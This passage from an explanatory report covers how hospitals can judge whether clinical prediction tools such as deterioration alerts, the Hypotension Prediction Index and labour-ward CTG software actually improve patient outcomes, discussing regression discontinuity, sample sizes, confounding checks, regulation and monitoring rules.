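For serious harm, a ward with 3,000 monitored births a year would need 52 years of records before the launch and another 52 after it. Difference-in-differences needs about four times as many births, because it compares four uncertain rates instead of two. Allowing for trends, or for rates that vary between wards, requires still more births.

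Old records can replace some of the waiting. Even with unlimited records of births before the launch, the before-after study would still need about 70,000 births after it. That would take 23 years in one ward, or a little over nine months across 30 wards of the same size. In practice, only some of the old records are useful, since outcomes from the 1990s are a poor guide to what would happen today.

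Studying only women who trigger an alert, as Kaiser Permanente did with ward patients, also reduces the number of births needed. Suppose a ward where 1% of babies have acidaemia uses the tool that flags 80% of those babies and 15% of the rest. A before-after study of all births needs about 94,000 to detect a one-fifth fall in acidaemia. If the tool works only through its alerts, the whole benefit goes to the flagged women's babies, whose risk falls from 5.1% to 3.8%. Detecting that fall requires about 11,000 flagged women, from about 70,000 births.

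To compare women who trigger alerts after the launch with those who would have triggered them before it, the unit has to run the same version of the model at the same threshold on the earlier traces. It also has to count each woman from her first alert, because the staff's response to it can affect whether she triggers another. The unit should also report outcomes for women without alerts, in case the software falsely reassures staff.

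## Comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold

A regression discontinuity study compares the outcomes of patients who score just above and just below the alert threshold. If a tool alerts staff at a score of 65, a patient who reaches 66 triggers a response and one who reaches 64 doesn't, though the two are about equally ill. Because both patients can be on the same ward in the same week, this comparison may still be possible when a hospital has no ward without the tool and no good earlier period to compare with, for example because it switched on the tool in every ward at once, in the same month that it hired more nurses.

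### How the comparison works

A slightly faster pulse, or a blood result that arrives an hour late, can move a patient's risk score from 64 to 66, across the alert threshold. Among patients this close to the threshold, triggering the alert is largely a matter of chance, so those just above and just below it tend to be similar even in characteristics that nobody recorded. Weighting patients by their records can't balance those characteristics.

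*Abnormal Flagging of Prostate Specific Antigen Screening Tests* uses the same design to study another medical flag, the "abnormal" label that laboratories put on high results from the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Men just above and just below the limit have practically the same risk of cancer, so if those just above it get more follow-up tests, the label must be the reason.

The evaluator can't simply compare average outcomes on the two sides, because patients with higher scores are sicker. Suppose an alert prevents 8 emergencies per 100 patients, and each extra point on the score adds 1 percentage point to the risk of an emergency. If the evaluator includes everyone within 7 points of the threshold, the patients above it will score about 7 points more on average than those below it. Their higher risk offsets about 7 of the 8 prevented emergencies, so the alert appears to prevent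 only 1 per 100 patients.

The evaluator fits one line relating risk to score for patients below the threshold and another for patients above it, usually giving most weight to those nearest the threshold. The gap between the two lines at the threshold score of 65 is the estimated effect of the alert. This works if risk would have risen smoothly through 65 without the alert.

### When staff don't respond to every alert

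The design is called sharp if every patient gets the care the rule dictates and fuzzy if some don't (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2026, *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*). The design in this invented example is fuzzy because staff respond to most alerts but not all, and they give the same response to a few patients without an alert. Escalation means a patient needs emergency help or intensive care.

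| | Just below the threshold | Just above the threshold | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff gave the response | 10% | 70% | +60 points |
| Escalation | 46% | 38% | −8 points |

The alert prevents 8 escalations per 100 patients at the threshold. To estimate the effect of the response itself, the evaluator divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in treatment:

−8 / 0.60 ≈ −13 percentage points

Of every 100 patients at the threshold, 10 would get the response anyway, 30 wouldn't get it even with an alert, and 60 get it only because of the alert. If the alert works only through the response, all 8 prevented escalations are among those 60, a rate of about 13 per 100. But if a nurse who sees an alert checks the patient more often without starting the response, some of the other 40 patients may benefit too. Dividing by 0.60 then overstates the response's effect. A manager deciding whether to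 keep the alert needs the figure of 8 per 100, which doesn't depend on the alert working only through the response.

The division also makes the estimate less precise. Cattaneo and Titiunik describe a study by Goulden and colleagues of 156,028 emergency patients who had a D-dimer blood test for a suspected clot in the lung. Patients above a cut-off were much more likely to have a scan with contrast dye, and the study tested whether the dye harmed the kidneys. On the usual scale of kidney function, the estimated effect of crossing the cut-off was −0.1 (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 1.1), and the estimated effect of the scan itself was −0.4 (−4.9 to 4.0). The second interval is about four times as wide, which implies that crossing the cut-off changed the decision to scan for only about a quarter of patients.

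If staff or patients rarely follow the advice, the jump in outcomes may be too small to detect. *Effectiveness of an Emergency Department–Based Machine Learning Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Hekman, Cochran and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan to test a tool that scores older patients once, as they are about to leave an emergency department, and recommends a falls clinic for those at high risk. By April 2023 the tool had flagged 1,326 visits, doctors had referred 339 patients, and 45 of them had booked an appointment, or about 3 per 100 flagged visits. If a quarter of these patients would otherwise return with a fall, and the clinic prevents 38% of falls, as an earlier study suggested, the alert would prevent about 0.3 falls per 100 flagged visits. The researchers had designed the study to detect a difference of 10 per 100. They have since taken steps to increase bookings.

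### Checking whether the two groups are alike

An evaluator should first look for jumps in characteristics that the alert can't have changed, such as age and earlier illnesses. In the D-dimer study, patients above the cut-off were about ten years older than those below, but near the cut-off the difference was much smaller.

The next check is for bunching, meaning too many patients on one side of the threshold. A nurse who finds alerts a nuisance might delay entering a reading that would push a patient over 65. If nurses do this mainly for patients they aren't worried about, the patients left above the threshold will be sicker. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) explains that staff can influence a score without spoiling the design, as long as chance also affects it. The design fails if staff can control exactly which side a patient ends up on.

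The evaluator must also choose the bandwidth, which is how far from the threshold to include patients. A narrow band contains fewer patients, but they are more alike, while a wide band relies more on the fitted lines having the right shape. The conclusion should hold across a reasonable range of bandwidths and after the evaluator drops the patients closest to the threshold, where any manipulation would be concentrated.

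Finally, the evaluator can repeat the analysis at false thresholds, such as 55 and 75, where crossing the threshold doesn't trigger an alert. A jump there suggests that the lines fit the data badly. A hospital that ran a silent trial can do better by testing the real threshold in the period when staff couldn't see the alerts.

A study can pass all these checks and still mislead if something else changes at the same score. If the ward also moves every patient scoring 65 or more closer to the nurses' desk, the jump includes the effect of the move. The jump may also be too small if staff can see the score, because a nurse who sees a 64 may react much as she would to a 65. The study then measures what the alert adds to the displayed score, which may be little even if the tool as a whole helps patients.

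Scores that take only a few values cause another difficulty. *A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications* (Cattaneo, Keele and Titiunik, 2023) describes this as very common in medicine. NEWS, for example, comes in whole points, so no patient scores 6.9, and those who score 6 may be noticeably healthier than those who score 7.

### The Stanford study

Stanford Hospital in California used the Epic Deterioration Index, one of the less accurate scores in the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, to alert staff on general medical units. When a patient's score reached 65, their nurse and doctor got an alert with instructions to meet briefly, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive action. The instructions didn't require any particular treatment.

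*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) studied 9,938 patients on four units between January 2021 and November 2022, including patients from each unit from the day it started using the alert. The main outcome was escalation, defined as a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The study used each patient's highest score up to the time of any escalation or death. The main estimate comes from only the 963 patients whose highest score was within 7 points of the alert threshold of 65.

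| Outcome | Change at the threshold, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| Escalation or death | −7.0 | −16.6 to 2.6 |
| Transfer to intensive care | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Rapid response call or cardiac arrest | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |

In their checks, Gallo and colleagues found no bunching of scores at the threshold and no significant jump there in age, earlier illness or the time from admission to the highest score. They also ran the analysis on patients whose scores the staff couldn't see because their unit hadn't yet started or wasn't part of the project. In this group, escalations were 2.7 points higher just above the threshold, with an interval from −3.7 to 9.1, so there was no sign of a fall at 65 without the alert.

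The size of the benefit is much less certain. The interval runs from almost no effect to one escalation prevented for every five patients, and it includes zero if the bandwidth is wider than 9 points. With so few patients, only an estimate of about 10 percentage points or more could have been statistically significant, so if the true effect was 5 percentage points, the study could have reached significance only by overestimating it.

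Dinerstein (2024) points out in *The Epic Deterioration Index*, a critique on an advocacy group's website, that a combined outcome can be statistically significant when none of its parts is. That happened here, but this doesn't by itself discredit the result, because all the parts moved in the same direction and combining them gives the analysis more events. Dinerstein also suggests that patients scoring above 65 may have done better only because many were false alarms. If so, the patients with hidden scores should have shown a similar drop, but they didn't.

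A more serious problem with the combined outcome is that two of its three parts are decisions by staff, who knew about the alert. A nurse and doctor who have just discussed a patient may feel less need to call the rapid response team, even if the patient is no healthier. In the New Jersey study of the same index, calls to the team rose while deaths fell. Fewer calls could mean that staff prevented an emergency or that they responded to it too late. Deaths could help to show which happened, but the interval for deaths at Stanford is too wide. Gallo and colleagues report how often staff documented the meeting, but not what treatment followed.

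As in New Jersey, the estimate is for a whole package. Gallo and colleagues emphasise that it measures the combined effect of the alert, the meeting and the checklist. Hakimzada, a hospital doctor in New York who appraised the study, points out that it covers only one hospital.

The study is nevertheless better evidence than a simple before-after comparison, and it was easier to run than a trial. Stanford's ethics board exempted it from review and from patient consent. Gallo and colleagues cite a review that found only one trial of such scores that randomised individual patients. That trial found no significant difference in transfers to intensive care.

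### Scores that change after an alert

The Epic index updates every 15 minutes, so an alert can change a patient's later scores. The patient's highest score shows whether they ever triggered an alert, but it may not show how ill they would have become without one.

Suppose 100 patients peak at 64 and 20 of them need escalation. Another 100 peak at 66 whatever staff do, and 20 of them need it too. Another 25 sicker patients would have reached 80, but the alert prompts staff to give them oxygen, which improves their readings, so they also peak at 66. Ten of these 25 still need escalation, as they would have without the oxygen. The escalation rate is therefore 24% (30 of 125) at 66 and 20% at 64. The alert seems to cause escalations, although it had no effect on them.

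Gallo and colleagues acknowledged this problem and argued that the study would understate the benefit if alerts lowered the scores. They also found that patients near the threshold reached their highest score almost as soon as they crossed 65. This is only partly reassuring, because the same pattern would appear if treatment lowered the score immediately.

Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, shows that the error can be in either direction. After an alert, nurses may take more measurements and find worse readings, which raises the score. In one of Hait's simulated examples, this made a true reduction of 4 points look like 4.4. In another, alerts raised some patients' scores and lowered others', and the same 4-point reduction appeared as a 1-point increase. The changes in score cancelled out, so there was no bunching to detect, and narrowing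 the bandwidth didn't help.

In these examples, each patient has only two scores, with large changes between them. Hait doesn't claim that anything similar happened at Stanford. Using each patient's first score, which no alert could have affected, gave an average estimate of 3.9 points. This method works only if early and late alerts are equally effective. On a general ward, it may also leave very few patients near the threshold, since most patients who deteriorate don't arrive with a high score.

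Ghosh and Wager (2025), in *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs*, avoid the problem by instead estimating what would happen if a hospital moved its threshold slightly and kept it there. Their method includes the effects of each alert on later scores and alerts, then divides the total change in outcomes by the change in the number of alerts. The estimate would help a hospital choose between thresholds of 65 and 64, but not decide whether to have the tool at all. So far they have demonstrated the method on simulated glucose-monitor data.

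### Models and thresholds that change over time

Hospitals also change the threshold, and developers update the model. Suppose a clinic refers patients with a predicted risk of at least 10%, finds that it is referring too many, and raises the threshold to 15%. A patient with a predicted risk of 12% would have been referred in January but not in June, because of data from the patients who came in between. Statisticians call this influence of some patients on others "interference", and the ordinary design assumes there is none. If developers update the model too, a predicted risk of 12% may not mean the same in June as it did in January, so the evaluator can't simply pool patients from the two months.

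Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, deal with this by calculating counterfactual risk scores. These are the scores each patient would have received under every version of the model and threshold used during the study. Two patients with the same set of scores are comparable even if only one got the referral because they arrived at different times. The method has three steps:

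1. Calculate every patient's scores under all the versions, and condense them into a few numbers, since successive versions usually differ little.
2. Model how the outcome depends on those numbers, separately for patients who did and didn't get the intervention.
3. Use the two models to predict both outcomes for each patient, and average the difference over patients whose score under the latest version is close to the threshold.

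Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 simulated patients in a heart disease prevention programme. The threshold started at 10%. Once the first 400 patients had arrived, they adjusted it after every 100 patients to keep referrals at about 30%, and it settled near 18%. They estimated that referral raised the probability that a patient attended a preventive visit by 0.240 (95% confidence interval 0.193 to 0.288), compared with a true increase of 0.247.

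The method did less well when the model itself changed. In one example the model was recalibrated, and in another race and gender were removed from it. The estimates were 0.132 and 0.128, while the true effect was 0.090 in both. The intervals still included the true value, and over 2,000 repetitions the method had smaller errors than the four alternatives tested. The researchers advise hospitals to wait before the first update and to make later ones small and infrequent. A hospital would also have to keep every old version of its model.

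The method partly addresses Fosset and colleagues' complaint that evaluations can't keep up with changing software. However, it assumes each patient gets one score at a defined moment, such as a yearly check-up, so it doesn't solve the problem of scores that update every 15 minutes.

### Whether it could work for a labour-ward alert

This design works poorly for an alert that runs throughout labour. When it sounds, a midwife may turn the mother on her side, which can change the heart-rate trace and every later score. Women with long labours also have more chances to cross the threshold. If the screen shows the risk as a number, as Fit4Labour's does, midwives may also act on a risk just below the threshold.

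The design would suit a tool that calculates one risk half an hour after monitoring starts, hides the number and calls a senior doctor if the risk is 2% or more. But the study would need a very large number of births to detect an effect on babies. Suppose the tool is well calibrated, so that 2% of babies at the threshold would have acidaemia, and the call prevents a fifth of those cases. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 46,000 women, by the sample-size formula used for trials. Fitting a sloping line on each side of the threshold gives the estimate about four times the variance, which raises the number to about 186,000 women, all with risks near the threshold. If a tenth of women have such risks, the study needs 1.9 million births, about 20 times as many as a trial that randomised all women. Thirty wards with 3,000 monitored births each a year would take more than 20 years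 to reach that number.

Even with that many births, the result would apply only to women near the threshold. Midwives may already recognise the danger in women with much higher scores, as Gallo and colleagues suggest for ward patients, so the alert might help those women less. The comparison also wouldn't show whether the tool falsely reassures staff about women with low scores.

The design is far more practical for testing whether an alert changes care. If a senior doctor sees 30% of women just below the threshold and 50% of those just above it within half an hour, detecting the difference requires about 970 women near the threshold, or 9,700 births. One ward would take a little over three years to reach that number, and 30 wards would take less than six weeks.

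A unit that can still choose its threshold would do better to randomise it. A computer could randomly assign each woman a threshold of 1.5% or 2.5%, so that chance determines which women with a risk between the two trigger the alert. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* analyses studies of this kind. The evaluator can compare women in that range who trigger the alert with those who don't, without fitting lines, so the unit needs only about a quarter as many women in the range. This would be a randomised trial and would need ethical approval as one, but every woman with a risk above 2.5% would still get the alert.

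## Judging a non-randomised result and deciding on use

A hospital manager who reads a non-randomised study reporting that a tool cut deaths by a fifth has to decide how far to believe the result and what to do about it. Researchers have run randomised trials of a few tools after encouraging early results, and these cases give some idea of how often trials confirm such results.

### Predicting low blood pressure during surgery

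Low blood pressure during an operation can deprive the kidneys of blood. The Hypotension Prediction Index, which Edwards Lifesciences originally sold as part of a monitor, calculates a score from 0 to 100 from the shape of the arterial pressure wave. A high score means the patient's mean arterial pressure will probably soon fall below 65 mmHg. In the developers' external validation, the AUC for predicting such a fall five minutes ahead was 0.95.

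In *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) argue that this figure came largely from how the developers chose their data. The developers compared moments shortly before a fall in blood pressure with moments from the middle of a half-hour in which the pressure stayed above 75, so every selected moment with a pressure below 75 came before a fall. Suppose patients have a pressure of 70 at 1,000 moments, and a fall follows 300 of them. The selection keeps those 300 and discards the other 700, so a pressure of 70 seems to predict a fall with certainty, when the true probability is 30%.

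A model trained on such data needs to learn little more than the current pressure, which the anaesthetist can already see. The 2025 review *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* cites a study of 100 patients in which the index and the current pressure had a rank correlation of 0.99, so the index closely tracked the current pressure.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen knew of eight later validation studies. Three selected their data in the same way, and another three had results with the same suspicious pattern but didn't explain how they chose the moments without a fall. A buyer who counted all eight as support would therefore have counted much the same mistake several times. Only one of the eight compared the index with the current pressure. Ranucci and colleagues avoided the bias and got an AUC of 0.768, though from only 77 falls.

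The index still seemed to help in *Comparison of Hemodynamic Management by Hypotension Prediction Index or Goal-Directed Therapy*, a before-after study of patients having their bladders removed at an Italian hospital. The 67 patients treated before anaesthetists used the index had 633 episodes of low blood pressure in total, while the 65 treated with it had 225.

Most randomised trials have found that the index reduces low blood pressure. In a 2021 trial with 99 patients, *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, the usual measure of the depth and duration of low blood pressure fell from a median of 0.50 mmHg to 0.16 mmHg, although patients also spent more time with high blood pressure. A pilot trial with 214 patients found no reduction. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* reports the pilot researchers'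 possible explanations: the warnings came too late, the treatment instructions were too complicated, or anaesthetists ignored the alerts.

Preventing low blood pressure is meant to protect organs, but the trials are disappointing on that outcome. *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* pooled 11 trials and found that low blood pressure was less common with the index, but kidney injury did not differ significantly. In a lung surgery trial that *Year in Review 2025* describes, low blood pressure was also less common with the index, but 5 of 75 patients treated with the index had kidney injury, compared with 3 of 71 treated without it.

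*Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomised patients at 28 hospitals where staff already had experience with the index.

| Outcome | With the index (459 patients) | Usual care (458 patients) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury | 6.1% | 7.0% | 0.89 (0.54 to 1.49) |
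| Any complication | 31.9% | 29.7% | 1.08 (0.85 to 1.37) |
| Death within 30 days | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.35 (0.36 to 5.10) |

This doesn't prove that the index is useless. By the sample-size formula used earlier, a trial would need about 12,600 patients to have a 90% chance of detecting a one-fifth fall from a kidney injury rate of 7.0%. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues also didn't record blood pressure during the operations or whether anaesthetists followed the protocol, so they can't tell which step between the alert and preventing kidney injury failed.

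The before-after study's blood pressure result may well have been correct. But a hospital couldn't infer from it whether patients would have fewer complications, because low pressure may partly be a sign of poor condition rather than the cause of the damage. Cord blood pH is a similar surrogate outcome on the labour ward.

### Trials that agreed, and trials that didn't

Researchers at the University of Virginia found that premature babies have abnormal heart-rate patterns in the hours before doctors diagnose sepsis. They built HeRO, a bedside display of sepsis risk based on these patterns, and tested it in a randomised trial of 3,000 very small babies at nine hospitals. Babies with the display were 20% less likely to die, according to the UVA School of Nursing.

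HeRO and the INFANT software both analyse a baby's heart rate, yet INFANT made no difference, possibly because it graded a trace that midwives were already reading, whereas HeRO picked up something nurses couldn't easily see. It may also have helped that doctors can start treating sepsis at once.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports another success, a 2024 trial with 15,965 patients. The software warned doctors about patients whose heart tracing suggested a high risk of death, and fewer patients died when doctors got the warnings. Among the high-risk patients, 0.2% died of heart problems with the alert and 2.4% without it. The estimated 93% reduction is hard to believe, and its confidence interval runs from 44% to 99%, but the trial is good evidence that an alert can save lives.

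In the MARS-ED trial, a score predicted deaths among emergency patients better than doctors did, but showing doctors the score had no detectable benefit. ReachMD, a medical news site, notes that the trial took place at one hospital and was too small to test most clinical outcomes.

A reader should also check which result from a trial someone is quoting. In another University of Virginia trial, researchers randomised groups of beds on a cardiology floor to have or not have CoMET, a display that updates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. The protocol, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*, suggested that a nurse assess any patient whose score rose by 2 or more within three hours, but didn't require staff to act. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which funded the research, announced that CoMET had predicted decline very accurately in more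 than 10,000 patient visits, even during the pandemic (*Artificial Intelligence Tool Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Patient Deterioration During Pandemic*, 2024).

That result is about accuracy, and randomisation adds nothing to it. A hospital deciding whether to install CoMET needs the comparison between the two groups of beds, which is in the trial's main report, *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026). The non-randomised evidence is weak. Spaeder, Lee and colleagues found fewer cardiac arrests in a children's intensive care unit after it started using CoMET, but the fall was not statistically significant (*Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display*).

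We can't estimate a success rate from these few cases, because researchers choose which tools to test and journals choose which trials to publish. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* (Zah, Grbic and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 86 randomised trials of medical AI, 81% of which had a favourable main result. But the main outcome was accuracy or diagnostic performance in 54% of the 86 trials, and 63% took place at a single centre.

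Across medicine, observational studies agree with trials better than these examples might suggest. A Cochrane review updated in 2024 found that estimates from observational studies and trials differed by about 8% on average, although large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. The RCT-DUPLICATE project used American insurance records to imitate 32 drug trials. Its results correlated with the trials' at 0.82 overall, and at 0.93 for the 16 trials it could imitate closely.

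Without a randomised trial, the effect of a drug is easier to estimate than the effect of a hospital alert. Pharmacies record who got which drug on which day, and researchers can compare that drug with another for the same illness. When a hospital switches on an alert, it often retrains staff and reorganises its response team in the same month, which makes the alert's effect hard to separate from the effects of those changes.

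### How strong would hidden confounding have to be?

A Korean study published in January 2026, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, followed 2,906 ward patients who triggered an alert. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of them within 24 hours. Of these patients, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the other 1,497. After adjustment, the risk ratio was 0.54 (confidence interval 0.20 to 0.88).

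The E-value measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain a result like this. When the risk ratio is below 1, the evaluator first divides 1 by it, which here gives R = 1/0.54 = 1.85. Then

E = R + √[R × (R − 1)] = 1.85 + √(1.85 × 0.85) ≈ 3.1

To explain the whole result, a hidden factor would have to be 3.1 times as common among patients whose alerts went unanswered and also multiply the risk of cardiac arrest by 3.1, both after accounting for everything already adjusted for. If one of these links is stronger, the other can be weaker.

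The E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect, 0.88, is only 1.5, so a much weaker factor could make the result compatible with no benefit. Night shifts might be such a factor if staff answer fewer alerts at night and are slower to notice a patient in trouble. The upper end of the interval should perhaps also be closer to no effect. The percentages correspond to about 15 and 31 cardiac arrests, and a standard unadjusted calculation from those counts gives an interval from 0.28 to 0.95.

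The E-value covers only confounding, so even a high one does not rule out immortal time bias, which this study is also open to. Some patients may have had a cardiac arrest before anyone could respond to the alert, which would have put them in the unanswered group. If that happened to 15 of the 31, removing them leaves 16 arrests among 1,482 patients, or 1.1%, the same as in the answered group.

### Outcomes the tool couldn't affect

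A negative control is an outcome that the tool can't influence but that other changes in the hospital probably would. If it improves along with the main outcome, something other than the tool is affecting outcomes.

On a labour ward, babies born by planned caesarean can serve as a control, because their mothers never had the CTG software. Suppose that after the launch, admissions to the neonatal unit fall by 15% among babies whose mothers were in labour and by 10% among those born by planned caesarean. If the other changes affected both groups equally, the software's share of the improvement is

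1 − 0.85/0.90 ≈ 6%

The control has to be sensitive to the likely sources of bias. Admissions after planned caesareans would reflect a new admission policy or a shortage of cots, but not a new rule about drugs that strengthen contractions. The control also has to be measured precisely. If the 10% fall has a confidence interval from a 30% fall to a 15% rise, it provides almost no evidence about whether care was improving anyway.

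An evaluator can also repeat the analysis with a false launch date, a year before the hospital switched on the tool. If outcomes appear to improve by as much as they did with the real date, the original estimate probably reflects an existing trend.

### Do outcomes improve more where staff answer more alerts?

If alerts help only when staff respond, the benefit should be larger where staff respond to more alerts. Comparing individual patients is risky, for the reasons that undermine the Korean study, but an evaluator can compare whole hospitals or time periods. In this invented example, three hospitals introduce the same tool.

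| Hospital | Alerts answered | Fall in acidaemia if the alerts work | Fall in acidaemia if care was improving everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| B | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 90% | 15% | 10% |

The pattern in the third column would support the tool but isn't conclusive, because a well-staffed hospital can answer more alerts and may also be improving faster in other ways. A change within one hospital is more persuasive, for example if the benefit disappears during six weeks when a fault stops the alerts from reaching anyone's phone. With only three hospitals, or with outcomes as rare as acidaemia, chance can easily produce either pattern.

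### Registration and checklists

Someone who analyses existing records can try several outcomes, time periods and methods of adjustment, then publish the most favourable result. With 20 independent analyses of a tool that has no effect, the chance that at least one will be statistically significant is 64%. At Stanford, for example, the alert's benefit was statistically clear only when the analysis stayed fairly close to the threshold.

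Prior registration makes it harder for researchers to choose the main outcome, model version, alert threshold or analysis plan to suit the results, because they publish these before looking at the results. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues, for example, registered their trial before enrolling anyone. For a study of old records, the registration date is less informative because the researchers may already have seen the data, so readers also need the date when the researchers gained access to the outcomes.

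ROBINS-I is a tool for judging the risk of bias in a non-randomised study. The reviewer describes the target trial, then examines seven areas where the study could depart from it.

| Area | A question to ask about a labour-ward tool |
|---|---|
| Confounding | Did midwives put the most worrying cases in the rooms with the software? |
| Selection of patients | Did the study leave out women because of something that happened after monitoring began? |
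| Classification of the intervention | Did the researchers decide who "had the tool" only after seeing how staff responded? |
| Departures from the intended care | Did staff switch the software off during busy shifts? |
| Missing data | Did more babies have a cord blood test after the launch? |
| Measurement of the outcome | Did the person who graded the baby's condition know about the alert? |
| Choice of reported result | Does the published main outcome match the registered one? |

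The reviewer rates each area, and the overall rating can't be better than the worst area rating. This makes sense because careful adjustment for confounding can't undo immortal time bias.

The TARGET statement, by Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, is a 21-item checklist for reporting studies that emulate a target trial. Researchers who follow it describe both the trial they intended to emulate and what they did, which makes a misplaced time zero much easier to spot. Like TRIPOD+AI, it covers only reporting.

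### What regulators and assessors accept

Permission to sell a tool is not evidence that it improves outcomes. In the United States, software that analyses a physiological signal such as a CTG trace counts as a medical device, so a company needs the FDA's authorisation to market it. Most devices get this through clearance, which requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA seldom requires a trial of patients' outcomes for clearance, which helps explain why Abulibdeh and colleagues found so few such trials.

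The FDA also accepts real-world evidence, meaning evidence from routine care, if the data are relevant and reliable enough for the decision. It can approve a Predetermined Change Control Plan, which lets a company make specified updates to a model without a new application. Fosset and colleagues say the agency's approach covers a product's whole life, with continued local monitoring once hospitals use it.

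The European Union's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. A tool whose output could lead to unnecessary surgery is normally at least class IIb, the second-highest class, so an independent organisation called a notified body must check the company's evidence. That evidence must cover safety, performance and clinical benefit, but it needn't come from a randomised trial. The EU's AI Act treats AI devices that need such a check as high-risk and adds duties on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and monitoring, which the EU is phasing in.

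In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which products are worth using. It expects stronger evidence for tools that guide treatment than for those that only provide information. Zah and colleagues describe similar guidelines, under which tools used directly in diagnosis or treatment should have high-quality trial evidence, with a comparison that reflects ordinary care. In its framework for real-world evidence, NICE accepts non-randomised studies for some questions and recommends designing them to emulate a target trial. NICE can also recommend that the NHS start using a promising product while researchers collect the missing evidence.

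A supplier that says its tool is FDA-cleared or has a CE mark, the sign that it meets EU rules, is saying that it is allowed to sell the tool for a stated purpose. A labour ward still has to ask for evidence that babies do better with the tool.

### Starting with part of the hospital

A hospital can start using a tool on some wards and keep the others as a comparison, instead of rejecting it or installing it everywhere at once. If several wards are equally ready, managers can draw lots to decide the order, which takes almost no extra work.

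Korean researchers have moved in this direction with another tool that predicts cardiac arrest. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) examines its staggered introduction at several hospitals. Four of the nine researchers work for VUNO, which makes the tool. In October 2026, a team that also includes VUNO employees published the protocol for a stepped-wedge trial of the company's ward system (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*).

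Before the launch, the hospital should write down what would make it pause the tool. A ward with 3,000 monitored births a year has 750 in a typical quarter. If 1% of babies have acidaemia and 20% of women have an emergency caesarean, those 750 births include seven or eight cases of acidaemia and 150 caesareans.

| Rule for pausing | Chance of a false alarm in a quarter | Harm the rule is meant to detect | Chance of detecting it in a quarter |
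|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or more cases of acidaemia | 4% | Acidaemia rises by half | 34% |
| 173 or more emergency caesareans | 2% | Caesareans rise from 20% to 25% | 90% |

The ward would probably notice within three months if the alerts were causing many extra operations. It would have only an 81% chance of noticing a 50% rise in acidaemia within a year, and would be unlikely to detect a smaller rise. A year without a detected rise is therefore weak evidence that the tool is safe for babies. Wards that use the same tool should pool their figures.

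### Monitoring, and when to run a trial

Fosset and colleagues distinguish three activities that hospitals often confuse. Performance monitoring tracks the model's calibration and discrimination, its accuracy in different groups of patients, the number of alerts, and whether staff use it as intended. Clinical impact monitoring tracks what happens to patients, such as deaths, complications and length of stay. Neither compares the results with what would have happened without the tool, so neither can show that the tool caused a change. Showing that requires the third activity, generating causal evidence, for which they favour pragmatic and adaptive trials.

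One proposal is for a standing team to set limits in advance and, when a monitoring result crosses one, choose a response based on the finding. The team would include a clinician, a data scientist, a statistician or epidemiologist, a regulatory specialist, and a patient or community representative.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Calibration has drifted, but within the agreed limits and with no measurable effect on patients | Continue monitoring |
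| It is unclear whether staff and engineers followed the agreed procedures | Audit how the hospital is running the tool |
| Accuracy has fallen in a way that may affect patients, for example in one vulnerable group | Pause the tool or restore the old version for that group, find the cause, then run a trial that measures both the corrected model's accuracy and patients' outcomes |
| The tool has failed badly, or the definition of the disease or standard care has changed | Pause the tool and run a trial large enough to measure patients' outcomes before using it again |

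In one example, a sepsis model's predictions become unreliable three months after launch for patients aged 70 or over. The hospital turns off the alerts for those patients and finds that a change in working routines has altered when data reach the model. Engineers recalibrate the model, run it silently for seven days, and turn the alerts back on.

A seven-day test may be long enough for a common condition in a large hospital. But on the labour ward, it would cover about 58 monitored births, with a 56% chance that none of the babies would have acidaemia. The test could show that the software was running properly there, but not that its predictions were accurate again.

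The demand for a full trial after a serious failure is also hard to meet when outcomes are rare. A single ward would have to leave the tool off until a group of hospitals had run the trial. Deciding in advance what will trigger a pause is still valuable, because staff who are used to a tool and managers who have paid for it will find reasons to keep it on.

### A labour-ward tool with only a small retrospective study behind it

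The maternity unit described earlier tested a model on stored records of 500 labours, 40 of which ended with acidaemia in the baby. The supplier now wants to quote the results in a brochure.

| Claim | Does the study support it? |
|---|---|
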